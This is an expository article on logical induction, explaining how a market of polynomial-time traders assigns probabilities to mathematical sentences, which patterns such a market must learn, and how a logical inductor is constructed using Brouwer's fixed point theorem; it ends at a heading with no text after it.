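# Logical induction: how a market of simple traders learns every efficiently computable pattern

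## What is a logical inductor, and what counts as exploiting one?

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and of improving those probabilities as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices for shares in each statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that anyone may buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Roughly speaking, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited money from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

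A lot follows from this modest-sounding condition, because traders make money by spotting regularities that the prices have missed. From here on, a "pattern" means a regularity that would let some fast trader exploit any prices that kept ignoring it. A logical inductor has to learn every such pattern. A trader betting on a pattern needs no opinion about stocks the pattern doesn't involve, which is why the theory interests people who study reasoners much smaller than the world they have to reason about.

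### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer runs but doesn't know what it will output. The input might depend on a coin toss they didn't see. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, call this empirical uncertainty. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which the person has never calculated. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from facts already known. Unlike empirical uncertainty, it can be resolved by thought alone.

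Mathematicians routinely face logical uncertainty. When Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two). Probability theory, the natural place to look, has no way to express the question of how much they should raise it.

The trouble comes from one of its basic rules: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that φ is in fact true. Then φ is a theorem, because a long enough calculation proves it. In logic an implication holds whenever its conclusion does, so "1+1=2" implies φ, as does every other known truth. The rule now gives

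Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1+1=2) = 1.

If the digit is something other than 7, the same argument applied to the negation of φ gives Pr(φ) = 0. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly say 10%, but that breaks the rules whether or not the digit is 7. Every theorem must have probability 1 from the start, however long its proof, so only a reasoner who already knows all the theorems can follow the rules. Philosophers call that property logical omniscience, and they have recognised the difficulty since at least 1950, when I. J. Good wrote about it.

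An obvious repair is to suspend the rule until somebody has proved the implication. Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and others have followed. But this doesn't determine the probability before the proof is found, which is when we need it. Another repair is to start from some flawed but computable set of probabilities and update on each theorem as it arrives. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. The starting point therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the resulting beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates.

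### From Dutch books to efficient bettors

The classic defence of the probability rules is a betting argument due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in which a degree of belief is treated as a price. Someone who is 51% sure of a sentence S should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of an agent who is 51% sure of S and also 51% sure of not-S. A bookie sells this agent a ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses 2 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

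The encyclopedia's full article, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, states the general theorem that someone can construct a Dutch book against any betting odds that violate the probability rules. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, odds that obey the rules are safe, provided one is careful about which bets and losses count.

The argument also applies to logical sentences. Suppose the agent prices a share of φ at 10 cents when φ is true. A bookie buys the share for 10 cents and collects $1, so the agent loses 90 cents in every possible state of the physical world. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that an agent must be logically omniscient to be safe from de Finetti's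 bookie.

Avoiding sure loss is a strange standard of rationality. *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent who has no idea whether some sentence is a logical truth. Confidence of one half seems more reasonable here than certainty, yet it exposes the agent to a sure loss, while certainty based on a lucky guess doesn't. It is also unclear who could act as the bookie, since no mechanical procedure can tell in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. Kennedy and Chihara observed in 1979 that bad odds may go unexploited if taking advantage of them requires knowing some very complicated logical truth.

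Logical induction builds that last observation into the definition. Hacking and Eells had both asked for a weaker Dutch book condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it in two ways. They consider only bettors whose strategies a fast algorithm can produce. They also allow the reasoner to lose money, even with certainty, as long as no single bettor with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

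### The definition, piece by piece

The sentences belong to a formal language, usually that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe computer programs, so the sentences can also be about what programs do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a sentence stating that an opponent will cooperate in a game between programs that try to prove things about each other.

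A logical inductor learns what has been proved from a **deductive process**, a computable procedure that outputs a finite set of proved sentences, Dₙ, on each day n. Each day's set contains all the earlier ones. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. A sentence settles when the deductive process proves or refutes it.

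On any given day most sentences are still unsettled, so the theory needs a way to represent the remaining possibilities. A **world** assigns true or false to every sentence in the language. It is **propositionally consistent** if it respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives. For example, "φ and ψ" must be true in it exactly when φ and ψ both are. The worlds still plausible on day n are the propositionally consistent ones in which every sentence of Dₙ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues write PC(Dₙ) for this set.

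Plausibility is a very weak test. A plausible world may contradict arithmetic, as long as exposing the contradiction takes more than truth tables and the theorems found so far. Before the deductive process has produced "1+1=2", that sentence is false in some plausible worlds. The test is deliberately weak because a limited reasoner can check any finite part of a world against the connectives and a finite list of theorems, but cannot in general check whether it agrees with everything arithmetic implies.

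A **price** Pₙ(φ) is the probability the reasoner gives φ on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1, treated as the cost in dollars of one share of φ. A market is a computable sequence of such price lists. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner writing its beliefs in a huge spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The beliefs are written out explicitly to separate what the reasoner already knows from what it could work out. For example, most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count to check the same claim about a long sum of ones.

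A **trader** is a rule that gives buy and sell orders each day. Its order for day n has the form

Tₙ = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ,

where each ξ is a number of shares (negative for a sale) and c is the cash that changes hands. Suppose φ costs 40 cents on day 7 and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. The purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the record reads −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Each ξ may depend on all the prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order; this restriction is what makes it possible to find prices that withstand the traders at all.

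In one of the paper's examples of such a rule, the trader compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation, "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by δ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of the double negation. If φ is more expensive, it does the reverse. For example, if φ is priced at 40 cents and its double negation at 50, δ is 0.1, so the trader spends 4 cents and takes in 5. The payoffs of the two holdings cancel in every propositionally consistent world, so the trader keeps the 1 cent difference. As the gap between the prices closes, the size of the trade shrinks smoothly to zero.

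Only **efficiently computable** traders count. For each such trader, some algorithm must produce the order for day n in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. A trader allowed n³ steps can take a million steps on day 100, whereas one that needed 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience, and they note that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The limit applies only to the traders, and the market's own prices need only be computable.

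It remains to measure how well a trader is doing when many of its shares may never pay out. The answer is to value them in every world that is still plausible. Take a world W, and let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true there and 0 if it is false. In an early draft of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues spell out the trader's worth on day n as

Σᵢ≤ₙ Σ_φ Tᵢ[φ] · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

Here Tᵢ[φ] is the number of shares of φ bought on day i, and the bracket is the profit per share, which is what the share pays in W minus its price. Summing the product of the two over all sentences and all days so far gives one **plausible net worth** for each world W in PC(Dₙ). If a trader has bought a single share of an undecidable sentence for 25 cents, its plausible net worth will always be +75 cents in some worlds and −25 cents in others.

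The formal definition of exploitation gathers up all these figures, for every day and every world plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁(P) + T₂(P) + … + Tₙ(P)) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

Tᵢ(P) is what the trader buys and sells when its rule is applied to the market's prices. The trader **exploits** the market if this set is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is a fixed limit to the trader's apparent losses but no limit to its apparent winnings.

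A trader has no budget and can borrow as much as it likes, so the definition of exploitation needs a lower bound on net worth to exclude traders that win only by risking unlimited losses. A trader who buys a share of that undecidable sentence for 25 cents every day has a net worth of anywhere from −$25 to +$75 after a hundred days. The possible gain grows without limit, but so does the possible loss, so this trader doesn't exploit the market. The upper condition is easier for traders to meet because it uses their net worth in the most favourable world not yet ruled out, which makes the market harder to protect from exploitation.

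A market meets the **logical induction criterion** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the given deductive process. Such a market is called a **logical inductor**. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

### Two markets that fail

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share a day, even after the proof arrives on day 10.

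| Day | Cash spent so far | Net worth where "1+1=2" is true | Net worth where it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | +$4.50 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | no such world is plausible |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | no such world is plausible |

The trader's lowest possible net worth is -$4.50, on day 9, when a world in which 1+1 is not 2 is still plausible. On day 10 all such worlds stop being plausible. From then on each new share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The trader exploits the market because its net worth is bounded below but not above. Its strategy is simple and never uses prices or proofs.

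A market can misprice a sentence for a long time without being exploited. If the market in this example had kept the price at 50 cents for a thousand days and then raised it to $1 for good, the trader's winnings would have stopped at $500. Because they are bounded, this would not count as exploitation. But a market whose price approaches $1 can still be exploited if the price rises too slowly. Suppose the price is 1 − 1/n dollars on day n. The same trader's profit is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is only about $7.50 after a thousand days and $14.40 after a million, but grows without limit. To avoid being exploited in this way, the market must price every sentence the deductive process proves so that the daily shortfalls below $1 add up to a finite total.

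The other example involves shares that never pay out. Let φ and ψ be sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, although it can prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Until the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, there may be plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader loses the whole $5. After that, at least one of them is true in every plausible world. If exactly one is true, ten shares are worth $1 each and the trader is up $5. If both are true, it is up $15. The trader has therefore gained at least $5 in every plausible world, even though neither φ nor ψ is ever proved. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase daily and exploit the market.

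The prices are plainly wrong, because the market charges 50 cents for a pair of shares that cannot both be worthless. A definition based on cash would miss this, since the trader spends $5 and never gets anything back. Garrabrant and colleagues want the criterion to catch such mistakes, so they value the trader's holdings in plausible worlds.

The simplest such pair is an undecidable sentence and its negation. The trader doesn't have to wait for a proof, because exactly one of the two is true in every propositionally consistent world. If the market holds both at 40 cents, buying one of each earns 20 cents a day. If it holds both at 51 cents, selling one of each every day repeats the encyclopedia's Dutch book and earns 2 cents each time.

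Philosophers have long objected that an agent open to a Dutch book may never lose money, since it can refuse to bet or never meet a clever bookie. Alan Hájek adds that odds which guarantee a loss on one side of the bets guarantee a gain on the other, so one could equally argue for breaking the rules of probability. The objection has less force against logical induction, which uses the market only as a measuring device. An unbounded profit shows that the prices kept leaving out something a polynomial-time calculation could have supplied, and that is a fault in the beliefs whether or not anybody bets on them. It is less clear whether avoiding this one fault amounts to reasoning well. Garrabrant and colleagues say only that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning".

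### Why a small agent cannot hold a perfect world model

The digits of pi are a simple example, but any agent smaller than the world it lives in faces a similar ignorance. A world model is a hypothesis that gives a probability to everything the agent may observe. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside the world cannot store a perfect model, because the model would have to get every detail right, including the details of the agent itself. The part describing the agent would be as big as the agent, leaving no room for the rest of the world.

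Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the size limit in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their agent is a finite machine running inside a larger computation, much as an arrangement of cells can act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that follows a simple update rule. They prove that the finite size of the machine's internal state caps its capacity, so it can never produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. The theorem is not deep, and it leaves open how well such a machine might predict the parts of the world that matter to it.

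There may be a way around the storage problem. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe might be short enough to write down, and Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent could hold such a description and even be certain that it is correct. But the agent could work out at most a rough fraction of the consequences, so its remaining uncertainty would be logical. Ordinary Bayesian learning has no remedy for this, even under realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses. Bayes' rule adjusts the agent's confidence in a hypothesis according to the probability the hypothesis gave to what the agent then saw. If the agent can't calculate that probability, it can't tell how much to adjust its confidence.

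## Which patterns must a logical inductor learn?

A logical inductor learns from regularities among sentences, without first having to calculate what a hypothesis implies. It often learns a regularity long before anyone could check the sentences one by one. "Logical Induction" (2016) proves this for sentences that are all true, true at a steady rate, or tied together by logical relations.

### A trader for every pattern

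Garrabrant and colleagues begin with an informal argument. Suppose a fast method identifies a regularity in mathematics that the market's prices never come to reflect. Someone can then turn the method into a trader that keeps buying what is underpriced according to the regularity and selling what is overpriced. If this trader is efficiently computable, limits its risk and keeps profiting forever, it exploits the market. But no efficiently computable trader exploits a logical inductor, so the inductor's prices must come to reflect the regularity.

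As it stands, the argument is close to circular. The definition of a pattern already requires such a trader, so "a logical inductor learns every pattern" only restates the criterion. The substantive step is to show that a particular regularity is a pattern, which requires writing down the trader.

To exploit the market, a trader must place orders that are continuous in the prices and quick to compute. Its possible losses must also stay within a fixed limit every day, even while it waits for its bets to pay off. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. Every batch makes money, but the trader risks a larger loss each time before it sells. Its plausible net worth therefore has no lower bound, so it doesn't exploit the market. Much of the work in the proofs goes into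 keeping traders' possible losses within a fixed limit.

### Theorems that are quick to write and slow to prove

A simple reasoner can end up right about every provable sentence without anticipating any of them. It prices every sentence at $0, searches through all possible proofs, and raises a sentence's price to $1 when it finds a proof. The interesting question is whether prices can become accurate before the proofs are found.

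Suppose a program called prg takes a whole number n, runs for a very long time, and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it always does. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is a theorem, because running the program on n and recording every step yields a proof. The run may take far more than n days, but φₙ is quick to write down because it contains only the program's text and the number n.

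The theorem that covers this case is called **Provability Induction**. If an efficient algorithm generates a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and all of them are theorems, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the sentences φₙ are all provable, the market must learn to price φₙ close to $1 by day n, however long the proof will take. The price goes to $0 if they are all refutable.

To see why, suppose the market keeps pricing each φₙ at 90 cents, and φₙ settles on day 2ⁿ. A trader that buys one share each day has spent $90 by day 100, but only the first six sentences have settled, paying $6. The other 94 may still be false in some plausible worlds, and there the trader is down $84. The possible loss keeps growing, so this trader doesn't exploit the market, even though every share it buys will eventually pay.

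A more patient trader holds one share at a time. When its share settles, it buys that day's sentence and waits again.

| Day | Event | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys φ₁ | −$0.90 | +$0.10 |
| 2 | φ₁ settles; buys φ₂ | −$0.80 | +$0.20 |
| 4 | φ₂ settles; buys φ₄ | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| 16 | φ₄ settles; buys φ₁₆ | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| 65,536 | φ₁₆ settles | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |

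The trader has earned 40 cents in about 180 years. If it now buys φ₆₅,₅₃₆, it must wait until day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits, for the next 10 cents. But it never risks more than 90 cents, and it can repeat the trade indefinitely. Its plausible net worth is bounded below and not above, so it exploits the market, because the definition of exploitation has no time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader could profit faster, but the proof doesn't require faster profits.

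The trader in the actual proof must handle three complications. First, the price might dip to 90 cents only occasionally, so the trader waits for the dips. Infinitely many dips are enough to make it rich. Second, its orders must be continuous, so it can't jump from buying nothing to buying a whole share. With a margin of 10 cents, it buys nothing at 95 cents or above, as much as its budget allows at 90 cents or below, and a proportion of that amount in between, such as half at 92.5 cents. Third, checking whether a share has settled may take too long for a polynomial-time trader. On day n it therefore spends only about n steps on each check and treats a share as unsettled until a check succeeds, which delays its profits but doesn't reduce them.

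The trader can follow its rule without knowing that the sentences are all theorems. Another trader might use the same rule to bet that prg always outputs 0 or 1. It would lose its stake the first time it held a share on an input where prg output 2. The market doesn't have to respond to the losing trader, but it has to stop the successful one from winning forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the situation to that of the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas by intuition, often without proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

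Peano arithmetic gives a real example like prg. Take any computable function f, however fast it grows, and consider the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols". If arithmetic is consistent, each of these sentences is provable, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. By Provability Induction, the market must then learn to price the nth sentence near $1 by day n. Gödel showed that a consistent arithmetic can't prove the general claim that no proof of a contradiction exists at any length, and the market never becomes certain of that claim. The same reasoning applies to consistent theories stronger than arithmetic, and to any efficiently generated list of programs that all eventually halt. The market must learn to expect the nth program to halt by day n, even if running the program would take far longer.

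### What counts as learning in time

Garrabrant and colleagues have a name for getting the nth sentence right by the nth day. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities. The market assigns them to the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … **in a timely manner** if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

In the spreadsheet picture of a reasoner's beliefs, this means looking down the diagonal, which shows the belief about the nth sentence on the nth day. In the example above, φ₂₀ settles on day 1,048,576. A market that had learned the pattern by day 20 would price φ₂₀ correctly that day, more than a million days early. The definition puts no limit on how large N may be, so "timely" means that the market is ahead of the proofs once it has learned the pattern, however long the learning takes.

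Provability Induction covers the price of the nth sentence on the nth day, but the same result holds for any polynomial schedule. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then so are its even-numbered and odd-numbered halves. Applying Provability Induction to each half shows that the market eventually keeps up with two new sentences a day. The theorem also applies to φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, …, so if the market has learned this sequence by day 1,000, it will price the millionth sentence correctly by then.

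The Persistence of Knowledge theorem shows that, for large n, the market won't price a sentence correctly on day n and later move far from that price. If the limiting prices of the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … follow the pattern p₁, p₂, p₃, …, then the market learns to keep the price of φₙ close to pₙ on day n and on every later day.

Another result, Preemptive Learning, shows that a logical inductor can't keep learning late. Suppose the market always raises the price of φₙ to at least 70 cents at some point, but for infinitely many n, the price is still 50 cents on day n. A trader can buy a share at 50 cents, wait for the rise and sell at 70, making 20 cents whether or not the sentence is true. To prevent this, the market must learn to price φₙ at about 70 cents or more on day n.

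### Digits that look random

In many sequences, no fast algorithm can separate the true sentences from the false ones. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example that uses the Ackermann function, a computable function that grows extremely fast. In its usual version, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, while Ack(4,4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Let ψₙ be the sentence "the digit of pi at position Ack(n,n) is a 7". A long enough calculation would settle any of these sentences, but for large n nobody could finish it in time to use the answer. Provability Induction doesn't apply, because some of the sentences are presumably false.

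A sensible reasoner would give each sentence a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this requirement back to at least Savage in 1967, and note that it is hard to state formally. The digits of pi are fixed, so they can look random only to a reasoner who can't predict them. The definition of randomness therefore has to refer to what a limited reasoner could do.

Patterns are defined by picking out subsequences. A **weighting** gives each sentence ψₙ a number wₙ between 0 and 1, and these numbers must add up to infinity. If every wₙ is 0 or 1, the weighting selects an infinite subsequence. Fractional weights select sentences partially. An efficient algorithm must produce the rule for each weight, and the rule may depend continuously on the market's prices so far. For example, one weighting selects every third sentence, and another favours ψₙ when its price on day n is well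 below 8 cents.

Let tᵢ be 1 if ψᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is **pseudorandom** with frequency p, relative to the market, if for every such weighting

(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) → p as n → ∞.

In a pseudorandom sequence, no efficient method of selection finds a group of sentences that are true more or less often than the rest, even using the market's prices. If tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences were true, the sequence would be pseudorandom with probability 1.

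The theorem is called **Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies**. If an efficiently computable sequence of sentences ψₙ is pseudorandom with frequency p, and each sentence can be proved or refuted, then Pₙ(ψₙ) → p. If the Ackermann digits of pi are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, the market's price for ψₙ on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. The price of each ψₙ will still go to $1 or $0 once the calculation is done.

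Suppose instead that the market keeps these sentences at 7 cents. A trader buys them at that price, holding at most one share in total of unsettled sentences at any time. In the earlier example every purchase paid off, but here about nine in ten will be worthless, so the other tenth must cover the losses.

The definition of pseudorandomness ensures that the sentences whose shares the trader buys at 7 cents are not true less often than the rest. Each sentence eventually settles, so the trader always gets its budget back and can buy again, and its purchases add up to infinity. The number of shares it buys each day is therefore a weighting of the permitted kind, so in the long run 10% of the shares it buys must be shares in true sentences.

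The arithmetic is then simple. From some point on, at least 9% of the shares bought so far are in true sentences. Once the trader has bought K shares in all, it has paid 0.07K dollars. The true sentences are worth at least 0.09K dollars, except that a plausible world may still count the unsettled ones as false, which takes off at most $1. In every plausible world its net worth is therefore at least

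0.09K − 0.07K − 1 = 0.02K − 1 dollars.

After 1,000 shares this is at least $19, and it grows without limit. The trader may lose money before the 9% figure applies, but it buys only finitely many shares in that time, so its losses are bounded and it exploits the market. If the price stayed at 13 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

Provability Induction is a special case. If every sentence in a sequence is a theorem, all the sentences in any selection from it are true, so the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to give a short proof of Provability Induction.

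The 10% result assumes that the digits are unpredictable in the required sense. If that assumption failed because someone found a fast way to compute the digits, the market would do better. An efficient algorithm could then write down ψₙ whenever it is true and "not ψₙ" whenever it is false. The output would be a sequence of theorems, which the market would learn by Provability Induction.

Some sequences are only partly predictable. Suppose a quick test marks half the sentences, and 15% of the marked ones are true but only 5% of the others. The overall frequency is still 10%, yet a market that priced every sentence at 10 cents would lose money to a trader that bought the marked sentences and sold the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version of the theorem that lets the right probability vary from sentence to sentence. If no efficient method can improve on the test, the market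 must learn to price the marked sentences at about 15 cents and the others at about 5 cents. This version also covers some sequences that have no stable overall frequency because their truths come in long correlated runs.

### Relations between sentences

The theorems so far apply to one sequence at a time. But much of what mathematicians know about an unsolved problem is how its possible answers relate to one another, and the market can learn some of these relationships too.

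The program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, so exactly one of the sentences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true. Their prices ought to add up to $1, even if nobody has any idea which sentence is true.

Suppose a share of each of the three sentences costs 30 cents, and a trader buys one of each for 90 cents. Until the deductive process has worked through the computation, the trader may be down 90 cents in some plausible worlds. Afterwards, exactly one share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader is up 10 cents. If each share costs 40 cents instead, the trader sells one of each for a total of $1.20 and eventually owes $1. As long as the trader limits how much it has at stake at once, it can repeat these trades forever without predicting the output of prg. The sum of the three prices on day n must therefore converge to $1 as n grows.

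**Affine Coherence** extends this idea from sums to all linear relations. It concerns combinations of the form

Aₙ = c + a₁φ₁ + … + aₖφₖ,

which are best thought of as bundles of cash and shares. An efficient algorithm must generate the bundles, and there must be a fixed limit to their size. The amounts in a bundle may vary from day to day and may depend continuously on the market's prices. In any world, a bundle's value W(Aₙ) is what the cash and the shares are worth there. Its price Pₙ(Aₙ) is what it costs on day n. Call a world consistent if it agrees with everything the deductive process will ever prove. Each sentence's price approaches some final value, and P∞(Aₙ) is the cost of the bundle at these final prices.

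The theorem ties these three quantities together:

lim inf (lowest W(Aₙ) in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ).

The lim inf of a sequence is roughly the highest level that the sequence eventually stays above, give or take any small margin. A matching chain of inequalities holds for upper limits. So if every consistent world values the bundles between 20 and 50 cents, their final prices must lie in that range, and so must their prices on day n, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. Provability Induction again follows as a special case, where each bundle is a single share of a theorem.

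An implication is one kind of linear relation. Suppose that prg outputs 0 whenever a second program, helper, reports an error on input n. Then a share of "prg(n) = 0" is worth at least as much as a share of "helper(n) reports an error" in every consistent world. If the market prices the first at 50 cents and the second at 60, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep the 10-cent difference. The market must therefore learn to price the first share at roughly the price of the second or higher.

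Relations like these can leave individual prices open. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine seven sequences of sentences. At each position, exactly three of the seven sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which. The market learns to make the seven prices add up to about $3, for instance by pricing every sentence at 43 cents. If the deductive process then refutes one of the seven, its price falls to zero and the other six must average about 50 cents. Other relations may push some of these prices up and others down. The theorem requires the total to stay right throughout, but it does not by itself identify the three true sentences.

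The proof has two parts, one for each inequality. For the first, suppose that the final price of a single bundle is lower than its value in every consistent world. A trader waits until the current price is close to the final price and the deductive process has ruled out the worlds where the bundle is worth too little. It then buys the bundle every day and makes an immediate profit each time, much like the trader that kept buying "1+1=2" at 50 cents.

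For the second inequality, suppose that for infinitely many n, the market prices a bundle lower on day n than it eventually will. A trader can buy the bundle while it is cheap and sell it back after the price rises. Once the trader has sold everything, its profit no longer depends on which world is the real one.

The difficulty is again the budget. Suppose a trader invests $1 every day, and the investment made on day n returns $2 on day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent $1,000 but only the first 250 investments have paid out, so it is $500 in debt. The debt keeps growing, so the trader fails to exploit the market even though every investment eventually makes a profit.

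Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this problem in a lemma that they reuse in several proofs. Roughly, no efficient method can repeatedly earn a substantial guaranteed return by trading against a logical inductor. Suppose there is an endless series of investments, each of which will eventually gain at least 30% of its size in every consistent world, where size means the total number of shares bought and sold. Suppose also that a fast rule can work out each investment's size from the market's prices. A single trader can then manage them all. It scales down each new investment so that the sizes of those still at risk never total more than 1, which limits its possible loss on them to $1.

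The trader treats an investment as no longer at risk once it can verify that at least 90% of the investment's trading is over and that the investment is ahead by at least 20% of its size in every plausible world. The remaining trades can lose at most 10% of its size, so a profit of at least 10% is safe. The trader can then use the part of its budget committed to that investment for a new one. If the available investments didn't shrink towards nothing, these safe profits would add up without limit, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. The investments must therefore shrink towards nothing, and this gives the second inequality.

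### What "every pattern" covers

These theorems apply to every sequence of sentences or bundles that meets their conditions and that some algorithm can write down in polynomial time. The sentences can be arbitrarily hard to prove, and nobody needs to have noticed what they have in common.

The time limit comes from the choice of traders. If the definition allowed only linear-time traders, the general argument would still work, but the market would have fewer patterns to learn, and some of the theorems above might fail.

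A logical inductor learns each pattern separately. For every efficiently computable sequence of theorems, there is a day after which the market prices the nth theorem above 99 cents on day n, but no single day works for all sequences.

A logical inductor learns each pattern eventually, but there are always patterns it has not yet learned. On any given day, the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences, so some theorem τ must be priced at zero on day 1,000,000. An efficient algorithm can produce the sequence that is "1+1=2" on every day except day 1,000,000, when it is τ, because τ can be written into the algorithm's code. Since every sentence in this sequence is a theorem, the market must learn it, yet the price on day 1,000,000 is as wrong as it could be. The same construction works for any other day.

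## How can one set of prices withstand every efficient trader?

The theorems about what a logical inductor learns would apply to nothing if no market could meet the criterion. It isn't obvious that one can, because infinitely many efficiently computable traders react to the day's prices, and many of them make opposing trades. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one with an algorithm they call LIA.

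LIA has three parts. TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one. Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose within it. MarketMaker finds prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. MarketMaker is the easiest part to understand, because it works against any single trader.

### Prices that one trader cannot beat

The simplest case has one trader and one sentence φ. The trader's order for the day is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy at every possible price, and MarketMaker picks the price after seeing the formula. If the formula is "buy 0.9 − p shares", where p is the price in dollars, the trader buys below 90 cents and sells above. MarketMaker therefore sets the price at exactly 90 cents, where the trader does nothing and so can't make money whether φ is true or false.

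Some formulas never reach zero. If a trader buys two shares whatever the price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1, the most a share can be worth. If a trader sells whatever the price, MarketMaker sets it at $0. A continuous formula that never reaches zero must always buy or always sell, because a formula that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between.

With many sentences, the order for φ may depend on the price of ψ, and the order for ψ on the price of φ. Raising one price until the trader stops buying φ may start it buying ψ. To show that some list of prices still works for all the sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem. The theorem says that if a continuous rule sends every point of a cube to a point of the same cube, at least one point stays where it is. The cube can have any number of dimensions, so a list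 of m prices between 0 and 1 is a point in an m-dimensional cube. The rule they apply to it is

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ ordered at the old prices,

with anything below 0 replaced by 0 and anything above 1 replaced by 1. Adding shares to prices is a strange thing to do, as they admit, but it works. By Brouwer's theorem, some list of prices doesn't change under the rule. If the trader buys φ at those prices, the rule would push the price of φ up, so the price must already be $1. If the trader sells φ, the price must already be $0. Neither kind of trade can make a profit in any world.

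Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding these prices, and they may be irrational numbers that a computer can't write out. MarketMaker instead searches through all the lists of rational prices until it reaches one at which the order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The search must end, because all prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition. Each check is also finite, since an order that mentions m sentences has at most 2ᵐ combinations of true and false to check.

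The trader can therefore gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on. Its total gain stays below $1 forever.

### Why the orders must be continuous

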